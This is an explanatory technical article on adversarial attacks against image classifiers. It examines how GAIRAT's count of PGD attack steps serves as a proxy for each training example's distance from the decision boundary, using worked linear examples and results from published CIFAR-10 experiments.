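# Attack-step counts as a measure of how robust each training example is

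## Classifiers, adversarial attacks and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Classifiers that do very well on ordinary photographs still make mistakes when someone deliberately makes small changes to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice. The unaltered picture is called the natural example, the altered copy is an adversarial variant (or "adversarial example" in much of the literature), and the procedure that produces the copy is an adversarial attack. A classifier may mislabel some pictures after one small change but label others correctly throughout a standard attack. A picture's attack-step count is the number of small changes a standard attack makes before the classifier mislabels it. Researchers have used the count as a proxy for the picture's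 distance from the border between two labels, and to decide which pictures should weigh most when they train a classifier to withstand attacks.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and airplanes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network's input is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1.

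### From pixels to a decision boundary

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into positive numbers that add up to one, which people treat as probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training also needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is, usually the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. The loss is close to zero when the network gives the true class a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability goes to zero.

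Suppose a picture has only two pixels, so that every possible picture is a point in a square, and there are two classes, cat and truck. Let the cat logit minus the truck logit be $3x_1 + x_2 - 2$. The classifier outputs "cat" where this difference is positive and "truck" where it is negative. The decision boundary is the line $3x_1 + x_2 = 2$, where both classes have probability one half. A cat picture at $(0.8, 0.4)$ has a logit difference of 0.8, so softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. Lowering both pixels by 0.2 puts the point exactly on the boundary, and lowering them any further changes the classifier's output to "truck".

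Doubling both logits does not move the decision boundary or change any prediction, but it raises the probability of "cat" at the same point to 0.83 and lowers the loss to 0.18. So a confident prediction does not by itself mean that the boundary is far away, which is a problem for several of the methods below.

In a real network, the boundary is a curved surface in 3,072 dimensions that separates ten regions, and nobody can draw it or write down a formula for it.

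### Boundary distance

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the robustness of a classifier at a single point as the size of the smallest change that alters its prediction there. The term here is boundary distance:

$$d(x) = \min_{r} \|r\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{k}(x+r) \neq \hat{k}(x)$$

where $\hat{k}(x)$ is the predicted class. The definition refers to the predicted label and not the true one. For a correctly classified picture this makes no difference. A picture that the model already gets wrong still has a positive boundary distance, even though an attacker has nothing left to do.

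For a linear two-class model, the distance to the boundary is the size of the logit difference divided by a norm of the weights of that difference. The cat picture's Euclidean distance from the line is $0.8/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.25$. If distance is measured by the largest change to any one pixel, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, and the distance is $0.8/4 = 0.2$. With more than two classes, the distance is the smallest of these ratios across all rival classes. The nearest boundary does not necessarily belong to the class with the second-highest logit, because the gap to a lower-ranked class may shrink faster as the picture changes.

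No such formula exists for a neural network. DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current point, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. This procedure is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, so the length it returns is an upper bound on the true distance. How tight the bound is depends heavily on the attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool's perturbations were on average about five times smaller than those from a cruder one-step method.

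The size of a change also depends on the norm. Work on step counts almost always uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures a change by the largest amount it moves any single pixel value. The perturbation budget ε then caps the change to each pixel separately. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for this choice from how digital images are stored. With 8 bits per pixel value, an image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes below that size. They also pointed out that such changes can still do damage, because in a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, changing every input by ε can move the output by $\varepsilon m n$. This amount grows with the number of pixels, while the $\ell_\infty$ size of the change stays at ε.

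The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, eight times what the argument from storage precision would allow, and its justification is looser. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's standard leaderboard, adopts thresholds from earlier work on the understanding that no change within them should alter the true label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) decline to say which norm is best and note that none matches human perception perfectly. The choice of $\ell_\infty$ is largely a convention, but it makes the attack below very simple.

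### Robust examples and robust models

Boundary distance is measured for one picture and one model, whereas robust accuracy describes the model as a whole. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget ε. Equivalently, it is the share that are correctly classified and lie further than ε from the boundary.

Computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, since a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial variant exists. Researchers therefore need to report which attack they used with every robust accuracy figure they publish.

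Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that, after a decade of work, networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision. In the leaderboard data that Bunzel (2026) analysed in *VanillaBench*, the most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of natural test pictures correctly, and 75.28% under the leaderboard's standard attack. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on natural pictures.

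A single accuracy percentage also omits most of the differences between individual images. Durgule (2026) observes in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* that two models can have the same accuracy at the end of an attack even if one withstood many steps and the other failed immediately.

### Projected gradient descent

The attack whose steps are in question is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool for both attacking and training. Starting from a point $x^{(0)}$, it repeats one update:

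$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left( x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x \, \ell(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y) \right) \right)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters θ, and $\ell$ is the loss, normally cross-entropy. The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a change raises the loss and how steeply. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer that stuck.)

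The sign function keeps the direction for each pixel and drops the steepness. The $\ell_\infty$ norm limits each pixel's change separately, so where the loss is roughly linear, the best attack shifts every pixel by the full amount allowed, however steep the loss is for that pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in a single step. For two-class logistic regression, a linear model like the toy classifier above, it finds the worst possible change exactly. A deep network is only approximately linear, and the gradient at the natural example may be a poor guide further away, so PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

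The step size α is the distance each pixel moves per step. In the two-pixel example with α = 0.05, each step lowers both pixels by 0.05 and the logit difference by 0.2, from 0.8 to 0.6 to 0.4 and so on.

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ keeps the attack within its budget by returning any pixel that is more than ε from its value in the natural example to the limit. Implementations also keep each pixel within the valid range from 0 to 1. The projection is needed because the steps usually add up to more than the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a scale of 0 to 255. A pixel that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit after four steps, and the other three are useful only for pixels whose gradient has changed sign.

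Many versions of PGD start at a random point inside the budget instead of at the natural example, so two runs on the same picture can follow different paths. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of pictures. The runs ended in many different places, but their final loss values were close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture is about the final loss, not the number of steps needed to reach it.

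### Training on attacks

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Its objective has two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \right]$$

The inner maximisation looks for the change δ that maximises the current model's loss on a given picture. Nobody can solve it exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates the solution. The outer minimisation then adjusts θ to lower the average loss on the variants that PGD found. Each adjustment changes the model and makes the old variants outdated, so the procedure generates new ones for every batch. This takes a lot of computation because each PGD step needs its own gradient.

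Training on the variants may not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst variant changes when θ does. Danskin's theorem guarantees a decrease for smooth functions and exact maximisers, but neither condition holds here. Mądry and colleagues instead rely on the observation that the loss falls steadily in practice.

In the two-pixel picture, ordinary training needs a line that separates points, and adversarial training needs one that separates squares of half-width ε drawn around the points. That generally takes a more complicated boundary and a larger network, and it lowers accuracy on natural pictures. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy on natural pictures with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on natural pictures and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

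The adversarial training objective is an unweighted average over the training examples, so an image right next to the decision boundary counts as much as one that no attack within the budget can push across it.

### Why one attack is not enough

A model can learn to resist the attack it trained on without becoming robust to others. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step FGSM variants with a large perturbation budget, the networks overfitted to those variants and had no robustness against PGD. Training on PGD, which takes more steps, does not fully solve this problem, and researchers now report results under several kinds of attack.

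PGD-20 is the update above with 20 steps, usually on the cross-entropy loss. It maximises this loss within a fixed budget, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty, $\|\delta\| + c \cdot g(x+\delta)$. The penalty $g$ is a difference of logits that reaches zero once the attacker's chosen class has the highest score. Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to test defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and it succeeded on every picture. In later robustness tables, "C&W" often means PGD within the usual budget but with the logit difference as its loss, which is how Mądry and colleagues used it.

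*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a logit difference that stays the same when all logits are multiplied by a constant. The third searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, by more than ten percentage points in 13. One CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 79.67% against the cross-entropy version alone and 40.22% against the full set. Its logits were so large that the softmax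 had saturated and the cross-entropy gradient had nearly vanished. This is a form of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a model look more robust than it is.

Smaller gaps are common. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a widely used mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, once unmodified and once with a small defensive module added.

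| Attack | Standard adversarial training | With added module | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 49.12% | 58.66% | 9.5 |
| PGD-100 | 47.51% | 57.01% | 9.5 |
| C&W | 48.19% | 52.33% | 4.1 |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 47.28% | 3.0 |

Running the attack for five times as many steps does not change the apparent gain, but using a different loss function removes more than half of it. This is consistent with Croce and Hein's warning that the number of iterations is a misleading guide to an attack's strength, because the loss tends to level off after a few. Current practice reflects this. For example, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses ten-step PGD to choose among saved versions of a model and AutoAttack for the final result.

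The number of attack iterations can also be used to measure individual examples, by holding the attack fixed and recording how many steps it takes to flip each image's label. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) used the smallest such number as an approximation of the image's distance to the boundary, and gave images with low counts more weight in the training loss. It reasoned that a network has limited capacity and should use it where the boundary is close. This proposal assumes both that the step count indicates how close an example is to the boundary and that training should act on that information, and either assumption could fail without the other.

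## How the step count is computed

Adversarial training already runs PGD on every training example, so counting steps does not require a separate attack. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT) adds a counter to the attack and calls the result geometry-aware PGD (GA-PGD). The paper defines the count κ as the least number of PGD steps needed to turn a natural example into a variant the current network misclassifies, given a step size α and a step limit K. It uses κ × α to approximate the example's distance from the decision boundary. The paper's printed algorithm computes a slightly different count.

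### The algorithm

GA-PGD takes a natural example $x$ with its label $y$, the current network, the loss, the budget ε, α and K.

1. Make a working copy of $x$ and set κ to 0.
2. Run the network on the working copy. If its top class is $y$, add one to κ.
3. Take one PGD step of size α within the budget ε.
4. Repeat 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K steps.
5. Return the working copy and κ.

The network trains on the returned copy, which is the adversarial variant, and κ sets the weight of its loss. The attack continues after the network makes a mistake, because the goal of this kind of training is to reach the highest loss possible in K steps.

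Counting the steps adds almost no computation to training that already runs the attack. Each PGD step needs the gradient of the loss, so the network must already compute the logits for the working copy. Checking whether the largest logit belongs to $y$ then takes a single comparison. A ten-step attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes with or without the counter. Outside training, the attack must be run just to get the count. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 and K = 10, this takes 500,000 forward and 500,000 backward passes.

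GAIRAT's CIFAR-10 experiments use K = 10 with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, or the nearly identical 0.031 and 0.007. The count κ is therefore a whole number from 0 to 10. GAIRAT calls examples with low counts attackable and those with high counts guarded. An example can move between these groups during training, because the network changes with every update and the training procedure randomly crops and flips each picture before attacking it. GAIRAT therefore recomputes κ each time a picture comes up.

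### A worked run

The two-pixel classifier from the previous section outputs "cat" when the logit difference $3x_1 + x_2 - 2$ is positive. The attack runs on three pictures whose true label is "cat", with α = 0.05, ε = 0.2 and K = 10. As before, each step lowers the logit difference by 0.2. After four steps both pixels have changed by ε, the maximum allowed, so the remaining six steps change nothing.

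| Cat picture | Logit difference before each step | κ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5) | −0.3, −0.5, −0.7, −0.9, then −1.1 to the end | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, then −0.3 to the end | 3 |
| (0.9, 0.8) | 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, then 0.7 to the end | 10 |

The picture at (0.4, 0.5) gets κ = 0 because the classifier labels it a truck before the attack begins. The picture at (0.7, 0.4) passes three checks and fails after the third step. The picture at (0.9, 0.8) passes all ten. Its count of 10 is the maximum allowed, and no number of further steps within this budget would cause a misclassification.

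### What the algorithm really counts

Write $x^{(t)}$ for the working copy after $t$ steps, so that $x^{(0)}$ is the natural example. The printed algorithm returns

$$\kappa = \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_i f_i(x^{(t)}) = y\right]$$

where the bracket is worth 1 if the network classifies that copy correctly and 0 if it does not. This is a tally of correct predictions along the path. It equals the number of steps to the first error only if the network, once wrong, stays wrong.

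With two classes, it is fairly safe to assume that a wrong prediction stays wrong in later steps. A wrong prediction means that the true class has a probability below one half, so the cross-entropy loss is above $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. As long as every step raises the loss, the prediction cannot become right again. With more classes, the prediction can become right again even if the loss keeps rising. Suppose the true class has probability 0.40 and two rivals have 0.45 and 0.15. The network is wrong, and the loss is 0.92. If the next step changes the probabilities to 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, the loss rises to 1.02, but the network is right again. On CIFAR-10, this remains possible until the loss passes $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, because the largest of ten probabilities cannot be smaller than 0.1. Even then, a step that overshoots may lower the loss and make a correct prediction possible again.

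A picture that first fails at step 3 but is back in its true class at steps 5 and 6 gets κ = 5. Every copy before the first failure adds one to the tally, so κ can overstate the number of steps needed but never understate it. Likewise, a picture that the network gets wrong from the start scores 0 only if none of the later copies that the algorithm checks lands in the true class. Recording the step of the first failure instead would take one extra flag per example.

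The sum also stops at $K-1$, because GA-PGD checks the working copy before each step but not after the last one. If K were 3 in the worked run, the picture at (0.7, 0.4) would cross the boundary on the third and final step, but the algorithm would not record the crossing. The picture would score 3, the same as the one at (0.9, 0.8), which no attack within the budget can move across. With K = 10, a count of 10 covers both the examples that survive the attack and those that fail on its last step. The share of examples with κ = K is therefore an upper bound on the share that withstand all K steps. Fixing this would also take little extra computation, since the network has to process the final variant anyway to compute the training loss.

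Omitting the last check matters little for ranking examples. The repeated crossings could matter more, which is a reason to check which version of the count a given implementation uses. The GAIRAT code's README describes its weights as depending on "the least PGD step numbers needed for the misclassified adversarial variant", which matches the definition rather than the printed tally.

### Stopping at the first error

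Counting steps until the first mistake grew out of an attack that stops there. Jingfeng Zhang, the lead author of GAIRAT, had earlier worked with several of the same colleagues on friendly adversarial training (FAT). In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue that ordinary adversarial training is too pessimistic. The highest-loss variants of one class overshoot into regions that belong to another class, and a network struggles to learn from such a mixture. They propose to train on the mildest variant that still fools the network:

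$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(x'), y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \ell(f(x'), y) - \min_{j} \ell(f(x'), j) \ge \rho$$

The constraint requires the network's loss on some wrong class $j$ to be lower than its loss on the true class by at least ρ. The formula selects the variant that meets this constraint with the lowest loss on the true class.

In practice, FAT approximates this with early-stopped PGD, written PGD-K-τ. The attack runs for at most K steps. With τ = 0, it stops as soon as the network misclassifies the picture, and with a larger τ, it continues for τ more steps. For the picture at (0.7, 0.4) in the worked run, PGD-10-0 returns the copy with a logit difference of −0.1, just across the boundary. PGD-10-1 takes one more step and returns the copy at −0.3, which is as far as the budget allows.

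In the released FAT code, each example has a countdown that starts at τ. Each check that finds a wrong prediction lowers the countdown by one, or removes the example from the batch if the countdown is already zero. A correct prediction does not reset the countdown. By default, τ is 0 for the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data), 1 until epoch 90, and 2 until training ends at epoch 120. If τ equals K, no example can leave the batch early, and FAT becomes ordinary adversarial training.

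The code also logs the number of attack steps per example, as a measure of how much computation training takes. With τ = 0, an example leaves the loop as soon as the attack fools the network, or after K steps if it never does. The logged average is therefore the mean step count of the training set, although FAT doesn't use the individual values. GAIR-FAT, GAIRAT's combination of the two methods, puts the counter into this loop. With τ = 0, the tally always equals the first error, because the attack stops before it can return to a correctly classified point. But GAIR-FAT raises τ to 3 at epoch 40 and to 6 at epoch 70, so from epoch 40 on the tally can exceed the first error, as it can in GA-PGD.

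Stopping early helps accuracy on natural pictures. With a wide network on CIFAR-10, Zhang, Xu and colleagues report 89.34% on natural pictures and 46.13% under PGD-20, which is 2.0 and 0.3 points above the network of Mądry and colleagues. Whether stopping early reduces robustness depends on the attack and on which saved version of the model one tests. The GAIRAT paper retrained both methods and compared the best saved version of each. FAT was less than one point behind under PGD-20 (51.24% against 51.96%), but about five points behind under a stronger PGD with five random starts of 40 steps each (46.14% against 51.28%). For the versions saved at the end of training, the gap under the stronger attack was 0.28 points.

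### Random starts

GA-PGD as printed starts at the natural example, but most of GAIRAT's experiments started at a randomly perturbed one. The paper's appendix, in describing the comparison of weight functions, states that all PGD runs had a random start, with uniform noise between −ε and ε added to every pixel. For its largest networks, GAIRAT took the training settings from the FAT code, where the main training script also adds this noise by default before the first check.

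A random start changes what κ = 0 means. The GAIRAT appendix explains it as the score of a natural example that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. With a random start, the first check is on a noisy copy instead. In the two-pixel classifier, noise of (−0.15, −0.10) moves the cat picture at (0.7, 0.4) across the boundary, and its count drops from 3 to 0. Noise of (+0.1, +0.1) moves it away from the boundary and raises the count to 5. The two-pixel example exaggerates the effect, because random changes largely cancel out over 3,072 inputs. Still, noise can put an example very near the boundary on either side of it, so a count from a single run depends partly on chance.

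The main script in the FAT code also adds Gaussian noise at every step to help the attack escape local optima. The noise has a scale of 0.001, compared with a step size of 0.007. Two runs can therefore give different counts even from the same starting point.

Editing the code is a more reliable way to switch off the random start than using the command line. The script declares the option `--rand_init` as a `bool`, and Python converts any non-empty text to true, including the word "False". The option `--dynamictau`, which controls the schedule for τ, has the same fault. The README's recipe for recovering ordinary adversarial training sets τ to 10 and passes `--dynamictau False`. This leaves the schedule on, so τ is 0, then 1, then 2, and the run intended as a baseline is actually FAT. The GAIRAT README repeats the recipe, next to a command for its own code that sets all weights equal instead.

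### Counting under TRADES

TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, uses a different attack. It trains the network to be right on natural examples and adds a penalty when predictions on a variant differ from those on the original. The attack looks for the variant that makes this penalty large, and it does not use the label at all. In the FAT code's TRADES script, the quantity it climbs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities:

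$$\sum_i p_i(x) \log \frac{p_i(x)}{p_i(\tilde{x})}$$

The divergence is at its minimum of zero when $\tilde{x} = x$, so its gradient is also zero and an attack started there would never move. The FAT script and GAIRAT's TRADES version therefore start by adding very slight Gaussian noise to the natural example (with a scale of 0.001 in the FAT script).

The counter still adds one whenever the top class is the true label $y$, but the attack now increases the change in the predictions, which need not make them worse. For the two-pixel classifier, the divergence grows in both directions from the natural example, so the starting noise determines which way the attack goes. If the noise lowers the logit difference of the cat picture at (0.7, 0.4), the attack lowers it further and the count is 3, as before. If the noise raises it, the attack makes the classifier increasingly certain that the picture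 shows a cat, and the count is 10.

The picture at (0.4, 0.5), which the classifier mistakes for a truck, can even receive a high count. With upward noise, its logit difference rises from −0.3 to −0.1 and then to 0.1, where the prediction becomes correct, and it stays positive for the rest of the run. The picture therefore passes eight of the ten checks, so it scores κ = 8 and looks guarded even though the classifier got it wrong before any attack. A deep network has a curved loss surface and many more directions to move in, so we should not expect half of all examples to move the wrong way. But a wrong initial prediction no longer guarantees κ = 0, and counts from the TRADES version are not interchangeable with those from GA-PGD.

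Zhang, Xu and colleagues note in the FAT README that the released TRADES code uses a random start when it tests robustness, contrary to what the TRADES paper describes. They evaluated their own TRADES models without a random start to match the paper.

### Names and numbering

GAIRAT calls κ the geometry value. Later papers often call it the least number of PGD steps, or LPS, which fits the definition better than the printed tally. Durgule's 2026 study of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, uses "steps-to-failure" for the first PGD iteration at which the predicted label differs from the true one.

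Durgule's study numbers updates from zero, which shifts its step counts by one relative to GAIRAT's. A failure at step 0 means that the network was wrong after the first update, whereas a GAIRAT count of 0 means that it was wrong before any update. The study also leaves out test pictures that the network misclassifies without an attack, so it has no equivalent of GAIRAT's zero. The table compares the two conventions for an attack that starts at the natural example and a network that stays wrong after its first error.

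| When the network is first wrong | Geometry value κ, or LPS | Durgule's steps-to-failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before any step | 0 | left out |
| After step 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After step 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After the last step, K | K | K − 1 |
| Never | K | shown at the final step |

Durgule's runs begin at a random point within the budget, as do most of GAIRAT's. An image misclassified because of this random start alone will usually be recorded at step 0, since the network is usually still wrong after the first update. Images that survive the whole attack form a spike at the final iteration, where they can't be distinguished from images that failed on the last update. GAIRAT's highest count has the same ambiguity.

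Even after correcting for the shift, one cannot compare counts from the two papers directly. Durgule allows 20 steps and budgets of 0.1 or 0.2, several times the usual 8/255, with a step size of a quarter of the budget. Readers can interpret a count only if they know its α, ε, K, loss function and starting rule, and published settings are not always reliable. The GAIRAT appendix gives a budget of 0.031 for its plots of attackable and guarded CIFAR-10 examples, but a step size of 0.31/4, which is two and a half times the budget. This is presumably a misprint for 0.031/4. A step that large would move every pixel with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its allowed range on the first step.

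## What the step count implies about distance from the boundary

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* supports its claim that κ × α approximates a picture's distance from the decision boundary with plots rather than a derivation. The plots show the outputs of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on 1,000 training pictures from each CIFAR-10 class, with each picture's ten logits compressed to two dimensions. Pictures with low step counts generally lay near the border between the two classes in a plot, and pictures with high counts lay further away. However, the plots show distances between logits, whereas κ × α is a distance in pixel values.

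The paper also suggests that the approximation should work because adversarial training smooths the network's output around each example. If the smoothing is strong enough, the network behaves much like a linear model within the budget, and for a linear model we can work out exactly what the count means.

### A linear classifier

Take two classes, and let $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ be the true class's logit minus the other one. The classifier is right as long as $f(x)$ is positive. As in the two-pixel example, the $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary is the size of the logit difference divided by $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weights:

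$$d = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_1}$$

The loss rises as $f$ falls, so each PGD step moves every pixel by α against the sign of its weight. This lowers $f$ by $\alpha\|w\|_1$, the most that any change of that size can achieve, and it closes exactly α of the distance. The first mistake comes when the total movement exceeds $d$:

$$\kappa = \left\lfloor \frac{d}{\alpha} \right\rfloor + 1 \quad \text{if } d < \varepsilon$$

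The brackets mean rounding down, and the formula assumes that K steps are enough to use up the budget. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a picture at $d$ = 5/255 is 3/255 from the boundary after one step and 1/255 after two. It crosses on the third step, so its count is 3 and κ × α is 6/255. Within the budget, κ × α never exceeds the true distance by more than one step, which makes it a fairly good approximation, although one step here is a quarter of the budget.

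The expression for κ remains exact when pixel values are limited to between 0 and 1, as long as $d$ is the smallest change that also keeps every pixel in that range. Without this condition, a step may close less than α of the distance in the formula above, because the attack cannot darken a pixel that is already black.

The approximation fails for pictures whose distance from the boundary exceeds the attack's budget. After four steps every pixel has moved by the full 8/255, and the other six steps change nothing. A correctly classified picture can therefore only score 1, 2, 3, 4 or the cap of 10. Pictures at 9/255 and 90/255 from the boundary both score 10, so κ × α gives 20/255 for both, which is farther than the attack can move any pixel.

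Counts of 5 to 9 are impossible in the two-class linear case, so a real network that produces them must depart from that case. If each pixel kept moving in one direction, all of them would reach their limits by step 4. A first mistake at step 5 or later therefore requires at least one pixel to have changed direction or started late. Curvature can cause this because it makes the gradient vary with the input. With more than two classes, it can happen even if every logit is linear, because the cross-entropy gradient mixes the directions towards all rival classes in proportion to their probabilities, which shift during the attack.

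When κ × α exceeds 8/255, it must overestimate the distance to the boundary. With a step size α of 2/255, a count κ of 9 gives 18/255, but the attack has already found a misclassified copy within 8/255 of the example.

### What success and failure prove

Part of the linear result carries over to any classifier. Suppose the network gets the natural example right and the attack starts there. Each step moves a pixel by at most α, and the projection can only bring it back towards its original value. After $t$ steps, no pixel has moved by more than $t\alpha$ or by more than ε. If the network misclassifies the copy at that point, the boundary must be at least that close:

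$$d \le \min(t\alpha, \varepsilon)$$

The same holds with κ in place of $t$ for any count below K, because GAIRAT's printed count is never lower than the step of the first mistake. Under the usual settings, a count of 1 puts the boundary within 2/255, a count of 2 within 4/255 and a count of 3 within 6/255. Counts from 4 to 9 all give a bound of 8/255.

An attack with step size $\alpha$ needs at least $d/\alpha$ steps to cross a boundary at distance $d$, whatever the boundary's shape. A linear classifier gives this minimum, and curvature or a detour can only add steps. A low count is therefore good evidence that the boundary is close, while a high count may mean either a distant boundary or a poor path. The count also need not rank pictures correctly by distance. For example, a picture with a count of 3 could be 5/255 from the boundary, while one with a count of 7 could be 1/255 away.

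If the attack fails, we learn nothing definite about the distance to the boundary. The attack has tested only a few points along one path through 3,072 dimensions. It may have stepped over a thin misclassified region between 1/255 and 1.5/255 away, or become stuck at a local peak in the loss. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu et al., 2021) shows a picture that reached the cap of 50 steps under PGD but was misclassified at step 15 of a slightly different attack.

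Short attacks can miss many adversarial examples. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image models at a fixed budget, first with 10 PGD steps and then with 200, using five restarts at each of two step sizes. For ViT-B/16, 60.1% of the correctly classified images survived 10 steps, but only 8.4% survived 200. The short attack therefore missed a misclassified variant within the budget for about six in seven of the images that survived it. For DINO ViT-S/16, survival fell by only 2.0 percentage points. Across all 42 models, the survival rate at 10 steps had essentially no rank correlation with the size of the drop (−0.006).

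The same experiments show that an image is more likely to fail under a longer attack when the path of the short attack winds. Huang and colleagues compared the effect of the first step with what a linear approximation predicts. For some images, the first step fell well short of the prediction and later steps made up the difference. In one model, they matched these images with others that had similar margins before and after the short attack, but for which the linear prediction was about right. Only 33.3% of the first group survived 200 steps, against 91.7% of the second. In a subset of five models, 500 steps broke 27.9% of the images in the first group that had survived 200.

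These were ordinary pretrained models, and the main tests used the Euclidean norm, so the gaps are probably larger than in the networks that GAIRAT trains. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 lowered the robust accuracy of Gonçalves and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 by less than two percentage points. This gives the smoothing argument some support for that network, but a failed attack still does not establish a lower bound on an example's distance from the boundary.

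### Random starts

The bound $d \le t\alpha$ depends on the attack starting at the natural example. With a random start, a mistake after $t$ steps shows only that a misclassified picture lies within $t\alpha$ of the noisy starting point. The noise has already moved some of the 3,072 values by almost the full budget $\varepsilon$, so any count, including 0, proves only that $d \le \varepsilon$. This applies to most of GAIRAT's counts and to all of those that Durgule recorded.

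A random start also changes the counts themselves, even in the linear case. The noise itself hardly alters $f$, but pixels that start near the limit in the direction of the attack soon run out of room, while those near the opposite limit need up to $2\varepsilon/\alpha = 8$ steps to get across. If all pixels have equally large weights, their average movement from the natural example after $t$ steps is about

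$$t\alpha - \frac{(t\alpha)^2}{4\varepsilon}$$

until it reaches ε at step 8. A picture at 5/255 now typically scores 4 instead of 3, a picture at 7/255 scores 6 instead of 4, and one just inside the budget scores 8. With random starts, counts of 5 to 8 are therefore no longer a sign of curvature.

### The same boundary with different settings

The count also depends on settings unrelated to the boundary. The table gives the count for the same linear classifier and picture at $d$ = 5/255, with the attack starting at the natural example.

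| Settings changed | κ | κ × α |
|---|---|---|
| None (α = 2/255, ε = 8/255, K = 10) | 3 | 6/255 |
| α = 1/255 | 6 | 6/255 |
| α = 0.25/255 | 10 | 2.5/255 |
| K = 2 | 2 | 4/255 |
| ε = 4/255 | 10 | 20/255 |
| ε = 4/255 and K = 50 | 50 | 100/255 |

Halving the step size α doubles the step count and leaves their product unchanged, which is the best argument for multiplying the count by α. But this only works if the attack can reach the boundary. In the last four rows it cannot, because the steps are too short or too few or the budget is too small, so the count equals the step limit.

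In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) measured how much step size alone can affect an attack's strength. They attacked a small neural network that classifies network traffic as benign or malicious, using ten PGD steps and budgets of up to 0.30 standard deviations per feature. As the step size α increased from 0.005 to 0.10, the network's accuracy, averaged over the budgets, fell steadily from 0.776 to 0.674. The one-step attack FGSM gave an accuracy of 0.713, so PGD with very small steps was weaker than a single large step.

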